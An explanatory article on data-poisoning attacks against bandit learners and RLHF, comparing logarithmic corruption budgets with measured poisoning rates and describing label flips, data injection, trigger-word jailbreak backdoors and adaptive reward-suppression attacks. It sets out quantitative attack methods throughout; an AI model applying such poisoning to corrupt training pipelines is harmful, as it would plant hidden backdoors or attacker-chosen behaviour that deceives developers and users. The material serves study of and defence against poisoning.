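# Bandit attack budgets and RLHF poisoning rates

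## What are a corruption budget and a poisoning rate, and why do they seem to disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. These judgements come from hired annotators, public datasets and sometimes users, so someone who wants a model to misbehave can try to corrupt them, which researchers call data poisoning. Two lines of research bear on how much of the feedback an attacker has to control. One is mathematical and concerns bandits, which are simple learners that repeatedly choose among a few options. The other is experimental, with researchers training language models on doctored data and examining the results.

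### Bandits, horizons and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example. Visitors arrive one at a time, the site's software picks a headline to show each one, and the visitor either clicks or does not. Each of the K headlines is an arm. A click is a reward of 1, and no click is a reward of 0. The number of visitors, T, is the horizon. In the basic version, each headline has a fixed chance of being clicked, which the software does not know at the start. Software that learns under these rules is called a multi-armed bandit algorithm, or a bandit for short. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently.

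The difficulty is that the software learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. If it settled early on one that happened to draw a few clicks, it might never discover a better one. So it has to spend some visitors on headlines that currently look worse, and if those headlines really are worse, each such visitor costs it clicks. Regret measures the loss:

regret = T × (click rate of the best headline) − (sum of the click rates of the headlines actually shown)

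Suppose three headlines have click rates of 10%, 6% and 2%, and 100,000 visitors come. Always showing the best headline would bring 10,000 clicks on average. A bandit that shows the 6% headline 5,000 times and the 2% headline 1,000 times loses 5,000 × 0.04 + 1,000 × 0.08 = 280 of those clicks, which is its regret. With a good bandit algorithm, regret grows far more slowly than the number of visitors T, often in proportion to log T, so the share of visitors who see an inferior headline shrinks towards zero.

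### How comparisons train a language model

A click is a number that software can add up, but feedback on a language model's answers usually comes as a choice between two answers, because human raters struggle to give one answer an accurate absolute score and find comparing two easier (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides the usual procedure into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it replies in the right format, if not reliably well. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one, many thousands of times over. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

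To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r is a hidden reward, a number for how good people find an answer. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. If A's reward is higher by 1, they prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. The formula also allows for honest disagreement, so when the rewards differ by 1, about 27% of labels favour the worse answer even without an attacker.

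The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this quantity, averaged over all comparisons:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

W is the answer the rater preferred, and L is the one the rater rejected. If the reward model currently scores W two points above L, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. Swapping the label raises this to about 2.13, and training then pushes W's score down relative to L's instead of up.

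The language model then writes fresh answers to the prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The common choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization, PPO. The objective is:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer the model has just written, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat like those it learned from.

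PPO is fiddly, and it needs several large models in memory at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the language model that best meets the objective above has a known formula, and the formula also works backwards: one can read an answer's reward off how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model did. Putting that quantity where the reward model's score used to stand gives the loss for direct preference optimization, DPO:

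DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)] − β log[π(L | x) / π₀(L | x)])

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with scores computed from the language model. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates coming from comparisons the model currently orders wrongly. Dong and colleagues point out that DPO and the two-stage route would produce the same model if optimisation were perfect.

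### Training once or in rounds

Both routes can use comparisons collected before training began. This is offline preference learning, where the set of labels is fixed and no more can be requested. PPO does generate new answers during training, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) classes it with the iterative methods for that reason. But a PPO run against a finished reward model collects no new labels, so for someone who corrupts labels it is still offline.

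In online RLHF, the model's current behaviour affects which answers people compare next, much as a bandit's choice of headline determines which click rate it learns about. Developers start each round by updating the model on all the data gathered so far. They then draw a new set of prompts, have the current model (or a pair of current models) write two answers to each, obtain a preference for every pair and add the results to the data.

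Iterative DPO follows the same pattern and often needs less human labour. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, developers first fit a preference model to an existing set of human-labelled comparisons, which are the only human labels used. The language model then writes several answers per prompt, the preference model picks the best and the worst, and ordinary DPO trains the language model on those pairs. This cycle repeats with new prompts.

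A round usually covers many comparisons because updating a large model takes a lot of compute. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes this batch arrangement from the sequential one, in which the learner updates after every comparison. Bandit theory mostly assumes the sequential arrangement.

### Corruption budget and poisoning rate

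Suppose an attacker sits between the visitors and the news site. In the model from *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker sees which arm the bandit picks in each round and the true reward, then passes on either that reward or an altered one. The attacker has a target arm, which is not the best one, and succeeds if the bandit picks it in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds. An attacker who decides each corruption after seeing what the learner has just done is called an adaptive attacker.

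The corruption budget is the total change that the attacker makes to the feedback, and it can be measured in two ways. Jun and colleagues add up the sizes of all the changes to rewards. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, count how many comparison results the attacker altered. Both methods give the same number for clicks, since erasing one click changes the reward by 1 and alters one result. They can differ for star ratings. If an attacker takes half a star off each of 100 ratings, the summed reward change is 50, but the number of altered ratings is 100.

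A comparison label records which of two answers is preferred, so an attacker can only flip it or leave it alone. For a fixed dataset, the natural budget is therefore a cap on the number of flips. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) allow at most K flips among N comparisons (this K is unrelated to the number of arms).

Experimenters tend to report a poisoning rate instead, which is the share of comparisons in the training set that are poisoned. The poison count is the number of poisoned comparisons. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 42,537 comparisons, so a rate of 0.5% means roughly 212 poisoned comparisons. In a dataset of a million, the same rate would mean 5,000, which would be far more work for one dishonest annotator.

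### Flips, injections and triggers

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes two basic ways to poison a preference dataset. In a label flip, the attacker reverses which answer an existing comparison marks as preferred. The dataset stays the same size, and the attacker can use only the answers already in it. In data injection, the attacker adds new comparisons.

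Injection gives the attacker more freedom. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants a model to mention some company or group favourably. The attacker can take an existing prompt, write a good answer that compliments the company, and pair it as the winner against an answer that raters had rejected. The attacker can also pair the compliment against a disparaging mention of the same company, so that the reward model learns the sentiment as well as the name. A theoretical paper, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), gives the attacker still more freedom. It assumes that the attacker can construct a pair of answers that differ in any direction the attacker likes, and studies how few added pairs are needed to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of a target.

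Injection also makes the poisoning rate slightly ambiguous. If an attacker adds 500 comparisons to a dataset of 10,000, the poison is 5% of the original data but 4.8% of the data the model trains on. Baumgärtner and colleagues report the share of the original data, though the difference hardly matters at rates of a few percent.

Some attacks don't fit clearly into either category. Rando and Tramèr imagine a malicious annotator who writes a prompt, receives two answers from the model and marks the more harmful one as better. They simulate this by editing an existing dataset, adding a secret word to the end of some prompts and swapping the labels.

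The secret word makes this attack a backdoor, meaning that the harmful behaviour should appear only when the prompt contains a trigger ("SUDO" in their main experiments). On every other prompt the model should behave normally, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. An untriggered attack aims to change behaviour on ordinary prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues run both kinds on the same data. They flip the label in both, but add a trigger to the prompt only for the backdoor. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* also needs no trigger, because it aims to make the company appear in everyday answers.

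The two kinds of attack face different numbers of opposing labels, which are clean comparisons that push the model away from the attacker's target. If the attacker wants harmful answers to ordinary questions, every honest comparison in which a rater preferred the harmless answer is an opposing label. An attack triggered by a nonsense string that no honest annotator would type faces none, because no clean comparison shows the model how to respond to that string.

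A poisoning rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's goal and method. For example, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors* and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) both report the percentage of preference pairs with reversed labels. Both attacks combine the reversed labels with a trigger, so these percentages don't apply to attacks without one.

### The puzzle

Theoretical results show that an attacker can control a bandit over T rounds with a corruption budget that grows like log T, so the budget as a share of T shrinks toward zero as T grows. In experiments on reward models and language models, poisoning rates range from a few tenths of a percent to several percent.

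A budget that grows logarithmically quickly becomes a tiny share of the number of rounds, T. The natural logarithm of a thousand is about 7 and that of a million about 14, so a budget of exactly log T would be 0.7% of a thousand rounds but only slightly more than a thousandth of a percent of a million. Real budgets multiply the logarithm by constants, which can be large. The two figures also measure different things. The budget is a formula, in units of reward, for how the attacker's needs grow with the horizon, whereas a measured poisoning rate is the share of comparisons that was enough at one dataset size. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

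The remaining disagreement has three possible explanations. The reward model may smooth out the poison, because it fits a single scoring function to all the comparisons together and the language model learns only from its scores. Large batches may weaken the attack, because a model that updates rarely gives a corrupted label few chances to influence which feedback comes next. Or the attackers in the experiments may be too weak, because they prepare their poison before training starts and cannot react to what the learner does with it.

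## Why does a bandit attacker need to change so few rewards?

To make a bandit algorithm favour one arm, an attacker only has to lower the rewards of the other arms. A good algorithm soon stops picking arms with low rewards, so the attacker needs only a logarithmic budget. Jun and colleagues proved this first for an attacker who knows each arm's average reward, and then for one who has to estimate it during the attack.

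### Known averages

In each round, the attacker sees which arm the bandit picked and the true reward, then decides how much to subtract. A successful attacker subtracts nothing in nearly every round.

Let Δᵢ be arm i's true average reward minus the target arm's. An attacker who knew all these gaps could use what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone and subtracts Δᵢ + ε from the reward whenever the bandit picks another arm i, where ε is a small margin. An arm whose average reward is already at least ε below the target's needs no editing.

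Suppose the news site's three headlines have click rates of 10%, 6% and 2%, and the attacker wants visitors to see the worst one. With a margin of one percentage point, the other two must each appear to have a click rate of 1%. The attacker can do this by erasing nine in ten clicks on the 10% headline and five in six on the 6% headline.

The bandit now faces, in effect, a different problem, in which the target arm is the best and every other arm pays at least ε less. Suppose the algorithm comes with a guarantee that its average regret is at most C log T, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. The guarantee covers the altered problem too, because the altered rewards are the only ones the bandit ever receives. Each pick of a non-target arm adds at least ε to the regret, so:

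ε × (number of non-target picks) ≤ C log T

number of non-target picks ≤ (C / ε) × log T

The bandit picks the target arm in all the other rounds. The attacker changes the reward by at most Δᵢ + ε, on average, when the bandit picks arm i and leaves it unchanged when the bandit picks the target, so the total change also grows like log T (Proposition 1 in the paper).

The proof relies only on the bandit algorithm's regret guarantee, not on how the algorithm chooses arms. That guarantee is also the reason for using such an algorithm. An attacker would have to change more rewards if a worse algorithm kept returning to bad arms.

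Real attackers rarely know the gaps. They can instead use a crude method, subtracting the same amount A from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues show that this works if and only if A is larger than the biggest gap. If A is too small, some other arm still looks better than the target and the bandit settles on that arm. Overestimating the biggest gap still works, but it changes rewards more than necessary, since the attacker subtracts A even from arms that were barely better than the target.

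### Estimated averages

The paper's main contribution is an attack that needs no advance knowledge of the averages. One version is aimed at UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that gives every arm an index and picks the arm with the highest:

index of arm i at round t = average reward so far + 3σ √(log t / Nᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of times the bandit has picked arm i, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the bandit picks the arm and grows slowly while the bandit picks other arms, so the bandit eventually retries even an arm that looks bad.

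UCB starts by picking each arm once, and the attacker does nothing during those K rounds. After that, whenever the bandit picks a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring the arm's recorded average down to this level:

(target arm's average) − 2β − Δ₀

Here β is an error bar on the target arm's average. The attacker can compute it from σ and the number of times the bandit has picked the target. The attacker sets the error bars so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's observed average stays within its error bar of its true average in every round. Δ₀ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses.

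How often can the bandit come back to arm i? Right after an edit, the arm's average is at least 2β + Δ₀ below the target's. The target's average may slip afterwards if its early rewards were lucky, but by less than 2β. At least Δ₀ therefore still separates the two, and the bandit returns to arm i only if the bonus makes up the difference:

3σ √(log t / Nᵢ) ≥ Δ₀, which rearranges to Nᵢ ≤ (9σ² / Δ₀²) × log t

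With a small allowance for the opening rounds, and summing over the K − 1 non-target arms, this gives the first half of Theorem 2:

number of non-target picks ≤ (K − 1) × (2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) × log T)

The attacker edits rewards only in these rounds, so the formula also gives an upper limit on the number of altered rewards. The table lists this limit for Δ₀ = σ, using natural logarithms.

| Horizon (T) | Altered rounds, 2 arms | Altered rounds, 10 arms |
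|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 64 (6.4%) | at most 578 (58%) |
| 10,000 | at most 85 (0.85%) | at most 764 (7.6%) |
| 1,000,000 | at most 126 (0.013%) | at most 1,137 (0.11%) |

Between the last two rows, the horizon grows a hundredfold but the number of edits grows by only about 50%, because the bonus recovers very slowly. After N picks, arm i's bonus climbs back to Δ₀ only around round exp(N Δ₀² / 9σ²). When Δ₀ = σ, that round comes about 12% later with each extra pick, which is a delay of a few rounds early on and about 60,000 rounds by round 500,000.

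The second half of the theorem bounds the total reward change by Δᵢ + Δ₀ per pick of arm i, plus an allowance for noise that grows more slowly than the number of picks. If Δ₀ is proportional to σ, the total again grows like log T.

An attacker who knows the number of rounds, T, in advance can do better by making fewer, larger edits. If Δ₀ = 3σ√(log T), the logarithm in the bound cancels and the bandit picks each non-target arm at most three times, however large T is. At a million rounds, the attacker has to push each non-target arm's average about 11σ below the target's, but makes so few edits that the total change in reward grows only like Kσ√(log T).

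*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that needs nearly the same total change to the rewards without knowing the number of rounds, T, in advance. It starts with a modest margin and multiplies it by 1.1 each time the bandit returns to the arm. The bandit then picks a given rival at most 12 times in 10,000 rounds and at most 14 times in a million. Zuo also proved that any successful attack on UCB needs a total change that grows at least as fast as √(log T). For ε-greedy, another common algorithm, the minimum grows like log T.

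ε-greedy picks the arm with the best average so far, except in a dwindling share of rounds where it picks at random. Jun and colleagues simulated attacks on both algorithms with two arms, the target being the worse one. Over 10 million rounds, UCB picked the target 156 times without the attack and all but twice with it. The theorem would have allowed 147 exceptions at Δ₀ = σ, so the bound is very loose here. ε-greedy picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without. Most of the six exceptions must have been random picks, which no attacker can prevent. The algorithm explored with probability 1/t in round t, and at that rate about five random picks should land on the other arm in 10,000 rounds.

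### Bounded rewards

Jun and colleagues let the attacker subtract any amount from a reward, and the smallest attacks above depend on that freedom. Real feedback has a limited range. An attacker can lower a click only to a non-click, and a five-star rating only to one star. A comparison label leaves even less room, because an attacker can only flip it.

If rewards must stay within a range of width R, two arms' average rewards can't differ by more than R. UCB will therefore return to any arm whose bonus exceeds R plus the favourite's own small bonus, until it has picked that arm roughly 9σ² log T / R² times. For clicks, with R = 1 and σ = 0.5, that is about 31 picks of each rival arm in a million rounds. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) shows formally that UCB picks every arm at least log(T/2) times once T is large enough. An attack on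 UCB must therefore alter a number of rounds that grows at least like log T. Growth at that rate is also enough, since attacks of that size are known to work against any bandit algorithm.

A more realistic attacker may be unable to alter genuine feedback. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add fake records, such as reviews from invented customers, with ratings inside the valid range. The attacker waits until the bandit has picked a rival a set number of times (in proportion to log T), then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings, large enough to pull the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. The number of fake records for each rival again grows like log T. In a simulation based on film ratings, with ten films and a million rounds, UCB picked the least popular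 film 99.68% of the time.

This attack works only if the target's average is above the bottom of the rating scale. Otherwise, no honest-looking rating can make a rival look worse than the target.

### Raising the target instead

In the setting that Jun and colleagues study, it is a poor strategy to add fake clicks to the headline the attacker wants shown, much as people who cheat on review sites often buy praise for their own product. These attacks do the opposite. To make the 2% headline look like an 11% headline, the attacker has to add fake clicks to about nine in every hundred showings. If this works, the site shows the headline to nearly everyone, so the attacker has to keep adding clicks, roughly 9,000 over 100,000 visitors and 90,000 over a million. The number of fake clicks grows linearly with T, the number of visitors, and the attacker needs more of them the more often the site shows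 the headline.

Stopping early doesn't help the attacker much, because genuine feedback on the target keeps arriving and dilutes whatever the attacker has added. The bandit gathers almost no new feedback on the rivals, so dilution hardly matters for them.

There is one situation in which the attacker has to raise the target anyway. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study an attacker who can add fake records only before the bandit goes live, using ratings within the valid range. When the target's average is clearly above the minimum rating, pushing the rivals down is enough and the number of fake records is of order K log T. When the target sits at or very near the minimum, the attacker first has to lift its average by some amount ρ to make room. Roughly, the two parts of the bill are:

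fake records ≈ Tρ / R + 9σ² (K − 1) log T / ρ²

The first term counts the fake records that praise the target, and this praise has to withstand about T rounds of genuine feedback. The second counts the bad ratings given to rivals, and it falls as ρ rises because a higher target leaves more room beneath it for the rivals. The total is smallest when two-thirds of the fake records go to the target, and it then grows like T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3). As a share of T, this shrinks to zero, but slowly. For ten arms with clicks as rewards (R = 1, σ = 0.5), the formula gives about 124,000 fake records for a million rounds, or 12%, and around 1.4% for a billion rounds. So an attack can be sublinear and yet need a percentage of the data that would be large in any poisoning experiment.

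### Unknown algorithms

The oracle attack works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, but the attacker must know each arm's average reward. The attack on UCB doesn't require those averages, but the attacker must know which algorithm is running. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) showed that an attacker can succeed without knowing either.

Their attacker sees each reward before altering it, so it can record the true rewards and use them to compute an average and an error bar for every arm. When the bandit picks a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the largest gap consistent with the record, which is the difference between that arm's average and the target's, plus both error bars. This is almost certainly at least the true gap, so every rival looks worse than the target, and the regret argument applies as before. If the bandit's regret is logarithmic,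 so is the attacker's total change to the rewards.

Because the attacker doesn't know which algorithm it faces, it changes rewards more than necessary while the error bars are wide. In two-armed simulations over 100,000 rounds, this attack needed slightly more total change to the rewards than the tailored attack did against ε-greedy, and much more against UCB. The total still grows logarithmically in both cases, so switching to a different algorithm with logarithmic regret offers no protection against this type of attacker.

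All of this assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. Some algorithms have guarantees even when rewards change arbitrarily from round to round. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, found that these algorithms are vulnerable too, though attacking them takes a larger budget. Their regret, measured against the best single arm in hindsight, grows like T^α for some α between ½ and 1. For Exp3, the classic example, α is ½.

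Ma and Zhou work with losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Their simplest attack leaves the target's losses alone and raises the loss to 1 whenever the bandit picks anything else. Suppose the target's true loss is always at least ρ below 1. Every non-target pick then adds at least ρ to the regret. Total regret is at most of order T^α, so the bandit can make only about T^α / ρ such picks. This is the argument from Proposition 1 with a different regret rate. The total change to the losses is also of order T^α.

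If the target's loss can reach 1, the attacker faces the floor problem again and has to improve the target slightly. The summed change then rises to order T^((1+α)/2), which is T^(3/4) for Exp3. Ma and Zhou also proved a lower bound: an attacker who does not know which algorithm is running, and wants an attack that works on every algorithm with regret of order T^α, must make a summed change of at least order T^α. Their attack matches this bound when the target's loss cannot reach 1. It is still unknown whether the gap between T^α and T^((1+α)/2) can be closed in the other case.

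These budgets are much larger than logarithmic ones. In Ma and Zhou's simulations of Exp3 with a mediocre target arm, the attacker's average change per round, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 at a thousand rounds to 0.01 at a million. The bandit chose the target 98.5% of the time in the longest runs. With the worst possible target, the average change fell from 0.42 to 0.11.

### What keeps the attack cheap

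The attacker can succeed with a small budget because the bandit stops picking the arms whose rewards the attacker has to edit, and because the attacker sees which arm the bandit has picked before editing the reward.

The attacker needs to change so few rewards because the bandit shows the rival headlines less and less often. Suppose the news site instead showed a randomly chosen headline to 1% of its visitors for ever. With three headlines, two-thirds of those visitors would see a rival of the attacker's favourite, so the attacker would have to keep corrupting feedback from about 0.67% of all visitors. The number of changed rewards would then grow linearly with the number of visitors, rather than logarithmically. This protection would also make the site's own regret linear, because it would keep showing inferior headlines to a fixed share of visitors.

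The same thing can happen without any decision by the site. On a restaurant app, diners may review places that the app never recommended to them. Zeng and colleagues note that if clean feedback on the rivals keeps arriving at a steady rate, the number of fake records needed may grow linearly with T, because the attacker has to keep diluting that feedback. Clean feedback that tapers off over time does not have this effect.

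The arguments so far also treat arms as separate, so corrupting one arm's rewards doesn't affect the bandit's estimate of another. When a learner estimates a common set of parameters for all its options, corrupting the rewards of one can change its estimates of the others. For sequential decision problems with this structure, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that in some cases no attack with a sublinear budget can force a standard algorithm into the attacker's chosen behaviour.

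Seeing the bandit's choice matters because it tells the attacker when an edit is necessary. Ma and Zhou's attack is a simple example. The attacker fixes the rule for altering each arm's losses before the game begins and never revises it in response to the bandit's behaviour. During the game, the attacker only needs to know which arm the bandit has just picked, so that it can leave the loss unchanged if that arm is the target and alter it otherwise.

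An attacker who had to act before a randomised bandit chose an arm could not tell these rounds from the others. To copy the attack, they would have to prepare bad rewards for the rival arms in every round, and the bandit would not pick nearly all of the arms they prepared. Liu and Shroff say this is why their results are so much bleaker than earlier work on robust bandits, which assumes that the attacker commits to changes on all arms before the bandit picks.

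The timing of fake ratings can matter even when their number stays the same. Zeng, He and colleagues compared their fake-review attack with a version that added the same fake ratings, in the same numbers for each film, at random moments. UCB picked the target film in 99.68% of rounds with the planned timing and in 0.02% with random timing.

However, an attacker can sometimes succeed without seeing the learner's choices. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021) took over UCB this way by corrupting only the first 100 of 50,000 rounds. Ma and Zhou's attacker controls Exp3 by watching its choices, but Xu, Kumar and Abernethy point out that Exp3 is robust to attackers who cannot see them.

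## Does the small budget survive when feedback comes as comparisons?

The budget stays small against standard bandit algorithms, where an attacker who can only flip comparison results needs a number of flips that grows like log T. An attack on an online form of RLHF also looks small relative to the number of actions the learner takes, but it alters a large share of the comparisons the learner queries.

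### What a flip can do

The attacks on rewards with the smallest budgets make a few very large edits. Flipping a comparison can't do this, because it changes the recorded result by exactly 1.

Suppose a headline has had 10 clicks in 100 showings, and an attacker wants to lower its recorded click rate to 1%. Zeng and colleagues show that one fake record is enough if it can take any value, which here would be about minus nine clicks. An attacker who can only erase real clicks has to erase nine of them, each as it arrives. An attacker who can only add fake showings with no click has to add 900.

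In a comparison, a win for one option is a loss for the other, so an attacker who flips a rival's win over the target improves the target's record and worsens the rival's. Comparisons also remove the floor problem, because the attacker can always record the target as the winner, however bad it is.

### Clicks on ranked lists

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the attack on UCB to feedback that is either 0 or 1. The original attack might require subtracting 0.4 or 1.7 clicks, but here the attacker can only change a 1 to a 0. Rounding 0.4 up to 1 every time may waste edits.

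The second difficulty arises when the target's average has just dropped and erasing one click can't lower the rival's average enough. The attacker then keeps the rival's average below the most recent level that was attainable. That level was based on an older, cautious estimate of the target's click rate, so it is almost certainly still below the target's current average. Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do this by erasing at most the click that has just arrived.

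With this attack, UCB picks each rival at most 1 + 3 log T / Δ₀² times, where Δ₀ is again the safety margin. On the news site, the target headline has a click rate of 2%, so the margin can be only about one percentage point. The bound is then 414,000 showings of each rival in a million visits, which guarantees the attacker almost nothing. In a billion visits it is 622,000, or 0.06%. A logarithmic budget can therefore be a large share of a long run when click rates are low.

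Ranking software fills several places at once, so the attacker chooses other items to appear alongside the target, leaves their clicks alone and removes clicks on everything else to push it down the ranking. The budget still grows like log T. Zuo and colleagues tested this on film ratings, with lists of 10 drawn from 100 films and 100,000 rounds. The attack promoted the target about as well as erasing every click outside the chosen group, with a 40% smaller budget.

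### Duels between options

A dueling bandit picks two arms in each round and learns only which one won. Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *Dueling Bandit*, attacked a widely used algorithm of this kind, RUCB (relative upper confidence bound). It assumes that one arm beats every other arm more than half the time, and it looks for that arm by computing an optimistic win rate for each pair:

optimistic win rate of i over j = (wins of i over j) / Nᵢⱼ + √(c log t / Nᵢⱼ)

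Nᵢⱼ is the number of duels between the two arms so far, and c controls how much the algorithm explores. An arm stays a candidate as long as its optimistic win rate is at least ½ against every other arm. In each round, RUCB picks a candidate and pairs it with the opponent that has the highest optimistic win rate against it. Once only one candidate is left and no opponent's optimistic win rate against it reaches ½, RUCB pairs that candidate with itself.

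The attacker acts only when RUCB has picked a pair that includes the target. It then tosses a coin biased towards the target and reports that result in place of the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know people's true preferences. The rivals appear to lose to the target more often than not, so RUCB soon stops treating them as candidates.

Let q be the win rate that the attacker gives the target. The proof limits the number of duels between the target and each rival to:

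(√(c log T) + √(½ log(1/δ)))² / (q − ½)²

Here δ is the chance that the limit fails for that rival. With ten arms, 500,000 duels, c = 0.6, δ = 0.01 and q = 95%, the formula gives a limit of 93 duels per rival, or 837 in all, so the attacker flips at most 0.17% of the results. If the attacker sets q at 55% instead, the limit rises to about 7,500 duels per rival, because RUCB takes much longer to rule the rivals out. The number of flips also fell as the enforced win rate rose in simulations by Lyu and colleagues.

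With K arms, the number of flips grows like K log T. The number of rounds in which RUCB plays something other than the target grows like K² log T, because RUCB also runs duels between the other arms for a while, and the attacker doesn't flip the results of those duels.

This attack promotes the target. On the news site, that strategy took many fake clicks because genuine clicks kept diluting them. Here it takes few changes to the feedback because RUCB ends up pairing the target with itself, and such a duel provides no information. If a site always compared two different headlines, it would keep collecting genuine results against the target, and the attacker would have to keep altering a fixed share of them.

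Lyu and colleagues defend against this attack by adding a third term to the optimistic win rate. The term is c × A × √(log t) / (K² Nᵢⱼ), where A is the largest number of flips the site expects. It makes the algorithm slower to give up on an arm that seems to be losing. The algorithm's regret is of order K² log T + A√(log T), so the attacker can no longer take control with a logarithmic number of flips and would need a number almost proportional to T.

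However, the proof applies only after e^(K⁴/c²) rounds. For ten arms and c = 0.6, that number has more than 12,000 digits. At any realistic scale, the evidence therefore comes from simulations of 500,000 rounds, in which regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds against a budget of about 7,000 flips. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2025) and *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh) present defences for dueling bandits that also use contextual information.

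### Turning comparisons into rewards

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang and colleagues attack a learner that is closer to RLHF. An agent takes a sequence of actions, called a trajectory. It can only ask raters which of two trajectories they prefer, and it never sees a reward.

The agent uses the preference-to-reward interface from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), which turns raters' comparisons into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface first records one trajectory of random actions as a reference. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface returns a stored answer if it has one. Otherwise, it checks the reward functions that still fit the comparisons so far. If they all give nearly the same value for the new trajectory, it returns that value without querying the raters.

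Otherwise, the interface asks raters to compare the new trajectory with the reference m times and uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the difference in reward from the win rate. If the new trajectory wins 62% of the comparisons, its reward is about log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49 higher than the reference's. The interface stores this value and discards every reward function that no longer fits.

The algorithm sends at most d trajectories to the raters, where d is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of separate measurements needed to determine the reward function. If 605 situations each have their own unrelated reward, d is about 605. The raters make at most d × m comparisons in total, however long the algorithm trains. Wang and colleagues wanted this limit because asking about every trajectory would make the raters' workload grow with training and force the algorithm to wait for people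 at every step.

### Making everything else look worthless

The attacker has a target policy, which prescribes one action in every situation, and can intercept each comparison between a new trajectory and a reference trajectory. If the target policy could have produced the new trajectory, the attacker passes on the raters' true answers. Otherwise, the attacker replaces every answer with a random one that favours the new trajectory with probability σ(−r(reference)), which is how often the new trajectory would win if its reward were zero, the lowest possible value.

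Every trajectory outside the target policy now appears to be worth nothing, so the target policy appears to be the best one. A reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds good policies will therefore find it. The attacker needs to know the reference's true reward. If the target policy could not have produced the reference, that reward must also be zero, or the altered answers would contradict each other.

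The attacker alters answers only when the interface consults raters, which gives the bound on the cost:

altered comparisons ≤ d × m, which is of order d² / (ε²α²), ignoring logarithms

ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one, and α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. A flatter sigmoid makes it harder to read a reward off a win rate, so the interface needs more comparisons. For a fixed ε, the bound doesn't grow with the length of training at all.

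The floor problem returns because this attacker lowers the value of the alternatives without raising the target's. If the target policy's trajectories earn zero reward, every policy looks equally bad and the agent has no reason to choose the target. Yang and colleagues state that the learned policy is within ε/H of the target, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Their proof supports this only when the target's trajectories earn the maximum reward, H. If those trajectories earn at least ρ, the same argument gives a bound of ε/ρ.

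The simulation uses an 11 × 11 grid. The agent starts each episode in the centre and takes five steps. In every cell, its five possible actions have average rewards of 0.7 (up), 0.8 (right), 0.2 (down), 0.3 (left) and 0.5 (stay put), so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent always to move down, which is the worst action.

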